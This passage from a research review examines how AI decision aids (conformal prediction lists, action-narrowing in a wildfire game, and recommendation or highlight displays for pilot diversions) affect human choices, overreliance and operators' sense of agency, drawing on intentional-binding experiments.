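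This 80 percent is an average across all tracks, so it may not hold for each kind. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights over Iraq and nine ballistic missile engagements. At that ratio, a display that always read "aircraft" would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time but would miss every missile. Designers can calibrate each kind of track separately, but they need enough examples of the rare kind. The guarantee also fails if conditions change after calibration, which is likely in a war.

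Some evidence suggests that lists of varying length help people. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage guarantee. A longer conformal list signals more uncertainty, which may have shown participants when to take more care. This comparison does not show that a list works better than a single recommendation.

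It is less clear how a person should use the list, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) calls the best use of a prediction set "underdefined". The list for track B does not show which of the two identities is more likely, so the operator has to use other knowledge, such as the fact that friendly aircraft are due back. The method also suits identities better than manoeuvres. A track has one true identity, but several turns may be equally safe, so designers would first have to define a right answer.

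### The wildfire study

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested a system that narrows the actions a person can choose from. They recruited 1,600 people online, who each played ten rounds of a game on a ten-by-ten map of a forest. Players tried to keep as many tiles as possible from burning. Each turn, they put out the fire on one tile, while other burning tiles could ignite their neighbours.

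An AI agent trained on 150,000 simulated games scored each burning tile. The system rescaled the scores from 0 to 1 and let the player choose only among tiles within a set margin of the best. If five tiles scored 1.00, 0.95, 0.92, 0.60 and 0, a margin of 0.1 would leave the first three. (The real system also gave every tile except the best a small random boost, so that results would change smoothly with the margin.) At a margin of 1 the player could choose any burning tile, and at 0 the player usually had only the AI's choice.

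Unlike conformal prediction, this method gives no guarantee about how often the best tile is available. The researchers instead looked for the margin at which people played best. They also developed a search algorithm that tries a range of margins and then concentrates on the most promising ones.

At the best margin, around 0.1, players did 29.65 percent better than people playing without help and 2.31 percent better than the AI playing alone. The measure counts tiles that catch fire, so the first figure means roughly 30 percent fewer tiles lost. Since the AI alone was far better than unaided players, most of the improvement came from ruling out bad moves. The last 2 percent came from people choosing among moves that the AI rated almost equally.

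A well-chosen margin should do at least as well on average as either the person or the AI playing alone, because its two extremes reproduce those cases. Players also do not need to know when to trust the AI, because they cannot pick a faded tile to overrule it. ECA and IFALPA, however, want pilots to be free to reject every option, so the study offers little support for their version of the idea.

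Straitouri and colleagues also did not measure decision ownership. They say the margin controls the "level of human agency", by which they mean how much choice the system leaves. They recorded the state of the game, the players' moves and the rewards, but did not report asking players whether the moves felt like their own. They describe no time limit for each move and acknowledge that a toy game may not represent real tasks.

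### The objection that the system sets the menu

All these methods are open to Johnson and colleagues' objection to filtering, that whoever compiles the list can determine the outcome by leaving options out. A long list can also offer little choice. A pilot choosing among climb rates of 1,500, 1,600 and 1,700 feet per minute, for example, has almost nothing to decide. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices, whose alternatives could not improve the outcome.

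A poor menu of options could be worse for the operator than a direct instruction. The pilot might feel that the decision was theirs, and an investigator might treat it as theirs, even though the designers had already settled everything important. Critics of automation use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

The objection that a list may leave out good options applies at least as strongly to directive guidance, which offers only one. If that option is wrong, the operator has no other to consider. A list that includes the same option and adds others leaves out less. In the wildfire game, for example, the AI's first choice was always available, and a wider margin could only add options to it.

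Designers can also improve the list of options by testing how often it leaves out every action that would have worked, and by choosing options that differ in ways an operator might know something about. For example, a pilot choosing between a left turn, a right turn and a climb may see a storm on the left that the system has not detected. If none of the three is acceptable, the pilot should be free to do something else.

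The freedom to choose among three manoeuvres is worth less when time is short, and reading how the system selected them would use up some of the seconds left. If two aircraft are on a collision course, their systems would have to coordinate which one climbs and which descends before offering either pilot a list, so the pilots would have no say in the most important part of the decision.

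## The case for informing the operator without choosing

Advocates of continuous support want the system to keep the operator informed throughout the task, so that the operator has worked out much of the answer before an emergency begins. They think the number of options is the wrong thing to argue about, because an operator who receives three options, like one who receives a single instruction, starts from an answer the system has already reached.

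Diversions, in which a crew must choose another airport because the flight cannot reach its planned destination, show the difference between reasoning forwards and backwards. Suppose Hamburg closes because of a power cut while an aircraft is an hour away. A crew reasoning forwards starts with facts such as the remaining fuel, the weather and where the other flights bound for Hamburg will go, and works out which airports are suitable. A crew reasoning backwards starts with a screen that recommends Hanover, checks the runway, wind and fuel there, and accepts the recommendation because everything looks fine. But if the system has no data on traffic, the check won't prompt them to consider that many of Hamburg's other flights may also be heading for Hanover. A list of three airports has the same weakness, because the crew can check all three without thinking about traffic.

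In the doctoral dissertation *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang (2025) argues that people given a recommendation must review it as well as make the decision, and that the review can itself be hard when the decision is complicated. Designers usually try to help by explaining the recommendation. In an online experiment with 200 people, Zhang's group found that explanations reduced overreliance (accepting wrong recommendations) when decisions were easy, but helped less as decisions became harder. The participants were lay people matching short biographies to professions, so the result may not hold for pilots, who know far more about what to check.

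### Diversion begins before the emergency

*Resilience Through Appropriation* (Zhang, Storath and colleagues, 2023) describes interviews with eight experienced pilots, seven of whom had flown for German airlines. Each pilot recalled a difficult diversion and then commented on two mock-ups of a support tool, using the example of a passenger having a heart attack. In one, the pilot set criteria such as runway length and distance to a hospital, and the tool ranked the nearby airports. The other showed an unranked table of airports throughout the flight and marked details that needed attention, such as heavy rain expected at the time of arrival. If the pilot entered an emergency, the tool re-evaluated the table for that type.

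The pilots said they prepare for diversion all the time. They take extra fuel if the forecast is bad, choose an alternate airport before departure, and keep checking during the flight that it is still usable. They also try not to run out of options. After Hamburg closed, one pilot heading there landed at an airport on the way instead of going to Hanover, the planned alternate, because controllers at Hanover might have made the aircraft wait until it no longer had the fuel to go anywhere else.

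The researchers also cite Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378. Its landing gear did not fully retract after take-off from Crete, so the aircraft burned more fuel than planned. The captain passed up nearby Zagreb and tried to reach Vienna, probably because Vienna suited the airline better. The fuel ran out, and the aircraft crash-landed short of the runway. A display that kept showing how much fuel would be left at each airport might have made the danger clearer while Zagreb was still within reach.

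A tool that appears only in an emergency misses most of this preparation and would be unfamiliar when pilots needed it. One pilot, who had experienced four or five diversions in twelve years, doubted that pilots would be open to a system they used only during diversions.

The researchers then asked the pilots to imagine that the airport that looked best was unavailable because of a no-fly zone that was missing from the system's data. Seven of the eight said they would use a system only if they could rely on it, and they did not want to wonder whether it was correct while making the decision. One asked whether they would have to do that "every single time". Another said such a system "occupies me more than making the decision myself". In an emergency, a pilot already has to talk to the controller, select a new course and gather weather reports, sometimes from small paper printouts.

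Six of the pilots said they would double-check the system's output, and five said they would make their own decision before consulting it. Both answers are consistent with a pilot forming a view independently and then using the system to test it. A pilot who works this way doesn't have to rate the system's reliability separately, because any disagreement with it appears while the pilot is deciding. Zhang and colleagues use the term "appropriation" for the broader idea that users adapt a tool to their own purposes, including ones its designers did not foresee.

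The interviews give less support to hints over rankings. Five pilots preferred the mock-up that ranked airports, mainly because it was less cluttered and made good airports easier to spot. Two preferred the one with hints, and five said they would like a combination. Five also praised the chance to plan ahead in normal flight, which only the hints offered, but the researchers suspect that most pilots had not noticed this difference. The pilots watched demonstrations and could not try either mock-up.

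### A comparison with 32 pilots

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested continuous support with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. Each pilot flew a desktop simulator alone, with a tablet that showed a map and a table of nearby airports. The table gave the runway, weather, flight time and remaining fuel for each. Four groups of eight pilots used different versions.

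| Version | Before the emergency | During the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No table | Plain table |
| Recommendations | No table | Table ranked by suitability, with up to three airports recommended |
| Continuous support | Table with possible problems highlighted | Highlights adjusted to the type of emergency, with no recommendation |
| Combination | Table with possible problems highlighted | Up to three airports recommended |

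A crosswind of 16 knots, for example, might not matter in normal flight but could be critical after an engine failure, so the system would highlight it only then. The "AI" was a scoring formula the researchers had tuned by hand. Pilots who received recommendations could edit the criteria behind them.

Every pilot went through three scenarios in the same order, thinking aloud:

- **Engine failure.** An engine fails as the flight climbs out of Geneva towards London, which is moderately urgent. The system recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, and the researchers expected pilots to agree.
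- **Heart attack.** A passenger falls seriously ill over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, which is extremely urgent. The system recommended Casablanca. Four other pilots had told the researchers beforehand that they would rather fly to Faro in Portugal or return to Tenerife.
- **Airport closure.** Hamburg closes about an hour before landing, which is not urgent. The system recommended Hanover but did not take into account that diverted traffic was filling it up. The researchers took this scenario from a pilot's experience in the 2023 interviews.

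### What the study measured

In each of the first two scenarios, nearly all the pilots chose the same airport. Thirty of the 32 chose Paris Charles de Gaulle in one, and 31 chose Casablanca in the other, including seven of the eight without AI. Many would normally have preferred Faro to Casablanca, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. Therefore, only the Hamburg scenario could show whether the support changed pilots' choices.

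| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved against the baseline after the engine failure |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Combination | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Only the recommendations group overlooked traffic significantly more often than the baseline group (p = 0.02, one-sided test). Zhang and colleagues did not test the three AI versions against one another on this measure. The same test comparing the recommendations group (six of eight) with the continuous support group (four of eight) gives p ≈ 0.30, so the study does not establish that continuous support causes less overreliance than recommendations.

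A display can influence a decision without recommending an option. Half the pilots with continuous support chose Hanover, though the system had not recommended it, and the highlights may have influenced them. Several of the other airports, including Berlin, had slightly wet runways, which the table marked in red. Pilots in the baseline group dismissed the same runways with a short comment or did not mention them. One pilot with continuous support said the braking conditions were fine, but the red had made Hanover look more attractive.

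The evidence on speed is strongest for the engine failure. Continuous support (p = 0.025) and the combination (p = 0.006) were significantly faster than the baseline. Recommendations alone narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.066). The AI versions did not differ significantly from one another, although the researchers had expected continuous support to be slower than recommendations.

After the heart attack, pilots with the combination decided an average of 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone. The paper calls this difference significant, but only at a looser threshold of 0.1 (p = 0.073), and the confidence interval runs from about 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster. When Hamburg closed, nobody was in a hurry, and the groups took about equally long to decide.

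Some of the apparent speed of pilots with continuous support or the combination may come from work they did before the clock started. The researchers began timing when a pilot opened the tool or switched it to emergency mode, and by then these pilots had already had a couple of minutes with the table. This is hardly a flaw in the idea, since continuous support is meant to let pilots do some of the work earlier. But the study doesn't show whether the highlights helped or whether a plain table seen equally early would have worked as well.

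### How pilots reached their decisions

The researchers also used the pilots' spoken thoughts to record which airports they considered and how they chose. After the engine failure, all eight pilots in the recommendations group looked at the recommended airports, and only two also considered options of their own. With continuous support, six of eight considered their own options.

The heart attack left less time, and many pilots looked only at the first airport in the table, as research on expert decisions under pressure would predict. In the combination group, six of eight pilots treated the recommendation as confirmation of a decision they already had in mind, and many had prepared for Casablanca during normal flight. Only two pilots in the recommendations group used it this way. The others were more likely to start from the recommendation and then check it, which took time.

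When Hamburg closed, two pilots in the recommendations group and one in the combination group took the system's recommendation only after examining airports of their own choosing and finding none satisfactory. Others edited the criteria to see whether the system would rank their preferred airport first. One pilot could not get it to do so and reconsidered the decision, so a recommendation can also prompt more thought.

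These counts are minimums, since pilots don't say everything they think. The researchers also defined "self-generated" options broadly, so sorting the table by a different column or asking which airports the airline preferred counted as generating options. Hanover was one of the preferred airports. When Hamburg closed, all eight pilots in the recommendations group generated options in this broad sense, yet six of them chose Hanover without considering traffic.

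Independent reasoning may have helped. Only two pilots in that group thought of the traffic, and both were among the three who had ignored the recommendations. That fits the argument for forward reasoning, but with so few pilots it could easily be chance.

### What pilots said about it

In interviews afterwards, 30 of the 32 pilots said the tool's main benefit was quick access to a lot of information, which even the baseline version offered. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. All the pilots accepted the highlights, though some disagreed with particular ones.

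Some pilots commented on decision ownership. One with continuous support felt that "I'm using the system, not that the system is using me". Another, in the combination group, worried that the answer came so quickly that a pilot might simply go along with Hanover. Others felt that recommendations did not threaten their role, because questioning the system was part of their job.

Zhang and colleagues did not report ratings of perceived autonomy, sense of agency or felt responsibility. Each pilot used only one version, so none could compare how deciding felt with and without recommendations. The study gives some evidence that continuous support changed how pilots reached decisions, but it cannot show that the decisions felt more like their own.

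Later work from the German Aerospace Center adds the opinions of 14 more pilots, who were shown a tool that filters and ranks airports. Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz describe the study in *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, a paper for a 2025 German aerospace congress. The scenarios were a jammed rudder, which limited the crosswind in which the aircraft could land, and a loss of hydraulic fluid, after which the crew could lower the landing gear but not raise it.

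Pilots rated most of the tool's features favourably, but 13 of the 14 said that the filter for the airline's own airports did not cover airlines' operational needs. They wanted information about, for example, maintenance, medical care and ground handling. This supports the doubt some pilots expressed in the 2023 interviews that a system could cover everything relevant to a diversion. The study provides little evidence on whether continuous support works better than recommendations, because the tool offered a ranking, the researchers did not compare it with an alternative or time the decisions, and the pilots took part by video call without operating the tool themselves.

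### Options people think of themselves

Continuous support might strengthen ownership for a psychological reason. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) point out in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* that experimenters usually give people a set of options, whereas in everyday life people have to think of their own. They suggest that people might feel a stronger sense of agency when they act on options they generated than when they choose among options from someone else. On this view, feeling free involves being able to see possibilities as well as choose between them.

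They offer this as a hypothesis for future research. They cite an experiment by Kaiser and others in which people's behaviour and brain activity differed depending on whether they chose between options they had generated themselves or options they were given. This result doesn't show that people felt more agency when they generated the options.

A short search of PubMed and the web found no direct test of the hypothesis since 2013. The closest study it found, *It's About Time!* (Maj, Jasko and colleagues, 2025), reports a lower sense of agency after externally planned actions. But a plan differs from an option as Kalis and colleagues define the terms, because a plan usually involves a commitment to act, while an option is only a possibility under consideration. Maj and colleagues also found a stronger sense of agency after spontaneous actions than after planned ones. If that applies in a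 cockpit, a pilot who carries out a plan made an hour earlier might feel less agency than one who decides on the spot.

A direct test could pair pilots. One would think of three airports and choose one, and the other would choose from a list of the same three. Since their options would be equally good, any difference in their sense of agency would come from who had thought of the options.

Even if the hypothesis is true, continuous support may not always benefit from it. The table in the 2024 study listed the nearby airports with the closest at the top. After the heart attack, six of the eight pilots with continuous support considered only the first airport in the table. Nobody had recommended that airport, but it is doubtful that the pilots generated the option themselves.

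### Time to prepare

Continuous support depends on the operator having time to prepare before the emergency and on the emergency resembling what they prepared for. In the 2024 study, 16 pilots had a highlighted table during normal flight. Eight visibly used a prepared plan after the heart attack, but only two did after the engine failure and two after the closure of Hamburg.

The engine failure interrupted the pilots' preparation. They spent several minutes dealing with the engine before turning to the diversion, and by then the aircraft had moved and they had to reorient themselves. The closure of Hamburg made most of the preparation irrelevant, because pilots had mainly planned for an emergency that required a quick landing and now needed a suitable airport near the destination. Zhang and colleagues conclude that after such disruptions pilots tended to return to reasoning backwards from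 the recommendation. They suggest additional measures, such as withholding recommendations until the pilot has reached a decision.

The study probably also made preparation easier than it would be on a real flight. The incident came within minutes, and the pilots knew they were taking part in a study of diversions. Crews on ordinary flights might see the same table for months without needing it, and so pay it less attention.

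Operators may also come to rely too much on hints as they get used to them. In another experiment from Zhang's dissertation, 47 lay people made 50 decisions with AI recommendations, and their overreliance grew over time, even when the researchers split the work into ten short sessions. Those participants received recommendations rather than hints, but pilots who see reliable highlights on every flight might likewise stop looking for what the highlights leave out.

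Paul and colleagues avoided urgent malfunctions because a pilot who must land at once will take the next suitable airport and make little use of a support tool. Their results therefore do not apply to decisions under severe time pressure.

A collision alert is even more urgent. A TCAS II resolution advisory normally gives a pilot 15 to 35 seconds, far less than the 85 to 119 seconds that AI support saved after the engine failure. A display could still inform the crew earlier, for instance by showing a band of unsafe headings before any alert sounds. The traffic advisory already gives crews a little time to prepare, but they do not yet know which way they will have to go because the system has not selected a direction.

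## Whether more options strengthen the feeling of authorship

Advocates of alerts with several options often assume that choosing for themselves gives operators a stronger sense of authorship over the result. Psychologists have tested a simplified version of this idea by varying how many keys people can choose from. Other experiments suggest the opposite, because people also feel more in control when an action is easy to select, and a single clear instruction is usually easy to follow.

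### One, three or seven buttons

To their knowledge, Barlas and Obhi were the first to vary the number of available actions and measure the effect on intentional binding. They tested 24 students and excluded one for not following the instructions. Depending on the block, the students could press only the centre button of a seven-button pad, any of the three on the right, or any of the seven. Every button produced the same tone a fifth of a second later, so the students had no reason to prefer one button to another.

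The students timed presses and tones with the rotating clock described earlier. The reported averages imply that the gap between press and tone seemed to shrink by about 12 milliseconds with one button, 30 with three and 67 with seven. *Social Agency as a continuum*, a 2020 review, describes this increase as linear, but the only significant difference in overall binding was between seven buttons and one. The researchers tested it with a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. The difference was about 0.42 standard deviations and would narrowly miss significance in an ordinary two-tailed test (p ≈ 0.06).

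Oddly, nearly all of the extra shift in the press with seven buttons comes from the baseline, where no tone followed the press. In the baseline, people with seven buttons judged their press to be 58 milliseconds earlier than it was, on average, and people with one button judged it to be 36 milliseconds earlier. When a tone followed, the average was 11 to 13 milliseconds early, however many buttons they had. Barlas and Obhi argue that subtracting the baseline cancels out any effect of mental load, but this works only if load affects reports equally with and without a tone.

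The tone reports are better evidence. Compared with the baseline, the tone seemed 20 to 24 milliseconds closer to the press with three or seven buttons, and 11 milliseconds further away with one. The three-button and seven-button results would each differ significantly from the one-button result in a two-tailed test.

### The follow-up experiments

Barlas, Hockley and Obhi (2017), in *The effects of freedom of choice in action selection*, compared an instructed key press with free choices among two, three and four keys. Each press produced a pleasant or unpleasant chord after 100, 300 or 500 milliseconds. Half of the 44 students estimated the delay, and the other half rated their feeling of control over the chord from 1 to 6. A chapter of Barlas's doctoral thesis, *The Influence of Freedom and Choice in Action Selection* (2016), appears to be a manuscript version of the experiment.

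Barlas and Kopp used the same numbers of keys but replaced the chords with an arrow that pointed at random either in the key's direction or in another. They analysed data from 22 people, each of whom gave both estimates and ratings.

| Keys to choose from | Estimated delay, 2017 | Control rating, 2017 | Estimated delay, 2018 | Control rating, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 446 ms | 3.02 | 432 ms | 3.32 |
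| 2 | 441 ms | 3.43 | 419 ms | 3.50 |
| 3 | 436 ms | 3.68 | 413 ms | 3.70 |
| 4 | 428 ms | 4.09 | 407 ms | 3.87 |

The true delay averaged 300 milliseconds, so people overestimated it in every condition. Only the differences between rows are relevant to agency, and a shorter estimate counts as stronger binding.

The ratings are the more consistent result. In the thesis version of the 2017 experiment, they rose significantly with each increase in the number of keys. The number of keys accounted for 30 percent of the variation that remained after removing other factors and stable differences between people (partial eta squared = 0.30). In 2018, the figure was 19 percent.

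The results for binding are less consistent. The 2017 abstract reports that binding increased systematically with the number of keys. In the thesis version, however, only the four-key condition differed significantly from the others, with an effect size of 0.14, and none of those differences would remain significant after the usual correction for six comparisons. Barlas and Kopp did find a steady trend (p = 0.003), with an effect size of 0.22 for the number of keys, but the trend was absent when the arrow appeared after only 100 milliseconds.

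In the 2018 experiment, going from one key to four raised the average rating by only about half a point, while an arrow that matched the key raised it by 1.6 points. If this carries over to alerts, an operator's feeling of control may depend more on whether the aircraft does what they expect than on how many manoeuvres the screen lists.

Operators mostly have to answer for bad outcomes, so whether choice matters when things go badly is particularly important for decision ownership. The evidence conflicts. In another experiment in the thesis, choosing freely raised control ratings for pleasant chords (4.46, against 4.19 for instructed presses) but made no significant difference for unpleasant ones. This pattern did not appear in the experiment with one to four keys. Tanaka and Kawabata (2019) call earlier results on choice and outcomes inconsistent. They measured binding and found that free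 choice strengthened the sense of agency for unpleasant sounds, at least when people could not predict which kind of sound was coming.

### A larger study that found no effect

Scott, Ghanem and colleagues (2022), in *Depressive traits are associated with a reduced effect of choice*, ran a much larger test. They registered their predictions in advance and analysed data from 151 students, who took part online. An arrow showed the students which key to press, or a double arrow let them choose between two. A quarter of a second later, they heard a cash register if they had gained points or a klaxon if they had lost some.

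Free choice strengthened binding by only about 5 milliseconds on average, which was not significant (p = 0.19). A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no effect of choice by about six to one. The cash register sound strengthened binding by about 36 milliseconds compared with the klaxon, so the procedure could detect a difference of that size. Choice made less difference to binding in students who reported more depressive traits, although the correlation was modest (0.25).

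This result weakens the claim that any free choice strengthens binding, but it conflicts less with the earlier experiments than it seems to. Going from one key to two had shortened the average estimate by only about 5 milliseconds in 2017 and 13 in 2018. Scott and colleagues didn't test three or four keys, and they measured only the shift in the sound, not in the press. They also point to two earlier experiments in which choice strengthened agency. In one, the outcome was painful heat or an electrical sensation, and in the other it was a fine or a painful shock for another person. Choice may have a stronger effect when its consequences are more important.

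People quite reliably report feeling more control when they have more keys to choose from. The evidence that intentional binding also increases is weaker, especially for two or three options, about as many as most alerts could offer.

### Choosing a heading or dialling in a recommended one

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used a task closer to a real alert. The 13 participants came from a French aerospace laboratory and had no particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. Each watched an aircraft follow a planned route on a screen until another aircraft, circled in red, appeared in its path. The participant or the automation then had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. A green light and a sound confirmed the command, and after 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds a message announced whether the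 conflict was resolved.

| Condition | Chooses the heading | Sets it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Recommended heading | Computer | Participant | Participant |
| Heading set automatically | Computer | Computer | Participant |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Participants did a block of nine trials in each condition, in random order. After each trial they estimated the delay between engaging the command and seeing the message, on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. Under full automation they had no button to press, so they estimated the delay from the green light. At the end of each block they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

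Each increase in automation significantly lengthened the estimated delay and lowered the rating (p < 0.01). The effects were large, with a partial eta squared of 0.69 for the estimates and 0.79 for the ratings. Automation did not significantly affect the estimates at the shortest delay.

The most useful comparison for alert design is between full operator control and the recommended heading. In both conditions, the computer detected the conflict, and participants turned the same wheel and pressed the same button. The only planned difference was whether participants decided on a heading themselves or the display indicated one. Removing that decision weakened both measures of agency.

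Differences in success are unlikely to explain the drop. The recommended headings avoided the conflict, whereas participants who chose their own could fail to avoid it. People tend to feel more agency when they succeed, so this difference should have increased their sense of agency when they followed the recommendation.

The comparison is still limited as evidence about advice. The task was to dial in the indicated heading, and Berberian and colleagues don't describe anyone being free to reject it, so the heading was at least partly an instruction. People felt less agency with one recommendation than with none, but no condition offered a short list, and three recommendations might have felt more like one recommendation or more like an open choice.

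The ratings also have a simpler explanation. People who had not chosen the heading really had contributed less, so they should give lower ratings of how far they caused the manoeuvre. Everyone rated all four conditions, so Wen and colleagues' warning about such ratings applies here.

### When selecting an action is easy

In an influential experiment published in 2010, Wenke, Fleming and Haggard flashed an arrow too briefly for people to notice, then showed a visible arrow that indicated which of two keys to press. The press changed the colour of something on the screen. People felt more control over the colour when the hidden arrow had pointed the same way as the visible one, which made the right key easier to select. Some trials in the same experiment let people choose a key freely, and Barlas and Obhi report that control ratings were also higher when these made up three-quarters of the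 trials than when they made up a quarter.

*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) reviews this research and explains the effect of the hidden arrows as a signal that arises while a person is selecting an action, before the result is known. An action that is easy to select feels more like one's own. The review states that matching arrows did not make people respond faster, while Barlas states that they did. If they did, people might have judged their control partly by their response speed. Later work by Chambon and Haggard attributed the effect to selecting the action, not to carrying it out.

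Ease of selection affects the feeling of control most when the result is unexpected. In a related experiment in the review, people felt more control when a hidden cue had matched their action, but only if the effect was unexpected.

An instruction can also strengthen agency by improving performance. In one computer game that Pagliari and colleagues cover, players steered a dot that responded after a delay, and an assistant ignored their wrong commands. Players felt more agency with the assistant than when the dot obeyed every command, although they had less actual control. In a similar experiment, players still felt more agency when the researchers told them that the assistant was responsible for their better results.

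This research suggests that one clear cue could strengthen an operator's sense of agency and that a crowded menu could weaken it. But the findings may not apply to alerts, which operators have to notice, because the arrows worked without anyone noticing them.

Barlas reports that Damen and colleagues (2014) let people choose their action freely after a hidden or visible cue. With hidden cues, people felt more control when they acted in line with the cue. With visible cues, the effect reversed, and they felt more control when they went against it. The researchers suggest that people feel less agency when they know they are following an outside suggestion. A pilot who turns down a recommendation might therefore feel more agency than one who accepts it.

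Barlas's thesis also compares freedom and ease directly. Participants saw either a picture of a hand lifting its index or middle finger or a blank rectangle, followed by a coloured signal. White meant they could lift either finger, green meant they had to copy the picture, and red meant they had to lift the other finger. Both binding and control ratings were highest when participants chose freely after a blank rectangle.

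Participants' sense of agency was lower when they chose freely after seeing a picture, even though they could ignore it. Of the conditions in these experiments, this one is the closest to a recommendation that an operator may reject. The result suggests that a visible recommendation can weaken the sense of agency without restricting the choice. However, participants had to keep the picture in mind until the signal appeared, and this extra effort may partly explain the result.

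### Where each effect should be stronger

Having more options does not always make a decision feel harder, so the experiments on choice and ease need not contradict each other. In the 2017 experiment, students rated the mental effort of an instructed key press at 3.10 on a six-point scale and that of a free choice among four keys at 2.50, although they responded faster when instructed. With all four keys available, they could press any key without checking what the screen allowed. Barlas and colleagues also found no significant correlation between effort and either measure of agency.

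Effort does not always reduce the sense of agency. *The effect of cognitive effort on the sense of agency* (Van den Bussche, Alves and colleagues, 2020) notes that earlier studies had found effects in both directions. In its experiments, people reported more agency on trials that demanded more mental control.

Having several options should therefore strengthen agency most when all of them are acceptable and the operator can tell them apart quickly. A pilot with a minute to spare is in roughly this position when choosing between a left and a right turn in clear air, because the turns are easy to compare and the pilot decides which one to make.

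Ease of selection should matter more when the options conflict and a mistake would be serious. Suppose a pilot has fifteen seconds to choose between a climb, a descent and a right turn shown on a screen. The pilot starts to favour the climb, notices the turn, and is still undecided when time runs out. The pilot had more freedom with three options, but may feel less in control than if they had obeyed a single "Climb" instruction. Longer lists can also slow the response.

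A single instruction is easy to act on only if it agrees with what the operator already intends. At Überlingen, the instruction "Climb" conflicted with what the Tupolev crew intended. The experiments with hidden arrows suggest that conflict between possible responses lowers the feeling of control. If so, even one clear alert can weaken an operator's sense of agency when it contradicts their plan.

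These are predictions, because the key-press experiments never combined conflicting options with a deadline and a serious consequence. Researchers could test them by giving pilots either one recommendation or three, where half of the recommendations agree with a plan the pilot has just formed. If agency depends on ease, agreement with the plan should affect it more than the number of recommendations does.

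### What intentional binding measures

Much of this evidence depends on intentional binding, so it is weaker if binding reflects perceived causation and not intention. Scott and colleagues cite several papers for this objection, including work by Buehner and Hoerl.

The original comparison between voluntary presses and involuntary twitches cannot separate the effect of intention from that of perceived causation, because people may not believe that an involuntary twitch caused the tone. The baseline used by Scott and colleagues has a similar limit. The sound seemed to come about 84 milliseconds earlier when students had pressed a key than when it came by itself, but when they pressed the key, they both acted intentionally and, as far as they knew, caused the sound.

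Comparisons between numbers of keys are less open to this objection, because a press produced the tone in every condition. If binding reflected only the causal link between press and tone, it should not have changed with the number of keys. The objection applies more strongly to the autopilot experiment, where participants caused nothing under full automation. When the computer recommended a heading, they still engaged the command, but they could reasonably have credited the computer with part of the success.

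Memory is another possible explanation, because people report the timing only after they know how the event turned out. In the experiment by Scott and colleagues, the computer picked the cash register or klaxon sound at random after the key press, yet the sound changed the measured binding. The students' feeling as they pressed the key cannot explain that, so the measure must partly reflect what happened afterwards.

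Another weakness of the experiments that ask people to estimate a delay is that they usually have no baseline to subtract. Choosing a heading takes more attention than copying one. If the extra attention alone changes how people judge the next second or two, their estimates would differ between the two tasks even if they felt equally in control.

Binding may not be a single effect. Scott and colleagues cite recent evidence that how far the action shifts towards its result does not correlate with how far the result shifts towards the action. In the 2013 experiment, the press shifted most with seven buttons, while the tone shifted most with three.

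Binding and ratings agreed closely in the autopilot experiment, with an average correlation of −0.84 across the four conditions (negative because longer estimates went with lower ratings). But any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly across four points, so the correlation is weak evidence that binding and ratings measure the same thing.

In other experiments, binding and people's explicit sense of agency diverged. In *Priming determinist beliefs diminishes implicit (but not explicit) components of self-agency*, binding fell from about 100 to 77 milliseconds after a session intended to weaken people's belief in free will, but their explicit sense of agency did not fall. The drop in binding was small (0.25 standard deviations) and significant only in a one-tailed test. In another experiment in Barlas's thesis, both western and non-western participants felt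 more control over pleasant chords than unpleasant ones, but only the western group showed stronger binding for the pleasant chords.

Binding is still a useful check on ratings, but a change in binding alone is not enough to show that an alert has changed how much operators feel a decision is theirs. The evidence is stronger when ratings change in the same direction, as they did when the autopilot recommended a heading.

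### From key presses to trained operators

In the key-press experiments, every key was equally good, and the students could not learn to choose better. The experiments therefore isolate the effect of the number of available actions on agency, but they leave out most of what makes a decision someone's own, such as having a reason for it. If options matter to pilots mainly because pilots can use their judgement, these experiments may underestimate the benefit of offering several.

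The key-press experiments and the autopilot study may also overestimate how much extra options strengthen the feeling of authorship. A pilot who has practised responding to "Climb" many times may experience the climb as a skilled action of their own, unlike a student told to press the left key. Experienced operators often recognise a situation and immediately think of one good action, so a list of options could add little or get in the way. Neither set of studies tested people with such training.

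The experiments also differed in timing. In the 2013 study, students pressed whenever they liked. In the later experiments, participants responded as fast as possible, usually in well under a second, but pressing an incorrect key led only to a warning message. None of the experiments required participants to compare several plausible actions before a deadline.

The autopilot experiment had a realistic task and delays of up to 2.25 seconds, so it is the better guide to how a recommendation affects someone overseeing a machine. But it tested only 13 people, none with flying experience, so it cannot establish how large the effect would be in a professional crew. Pagliari and colleagues cite earlier aerospace research in which automation reduced pilots' sense of control, which suggests the effect may go in the same direction.

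The questions were also narrow. Participants rated how much control they had over a chord or an arrow, or how far they had caused a manoeuvre. Measuring perceived autonomy and felt responsibility requires separate questions, like those Faas and colleagues asked people overseeing simulated drones.

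## The drone experiment on choice and responsibility

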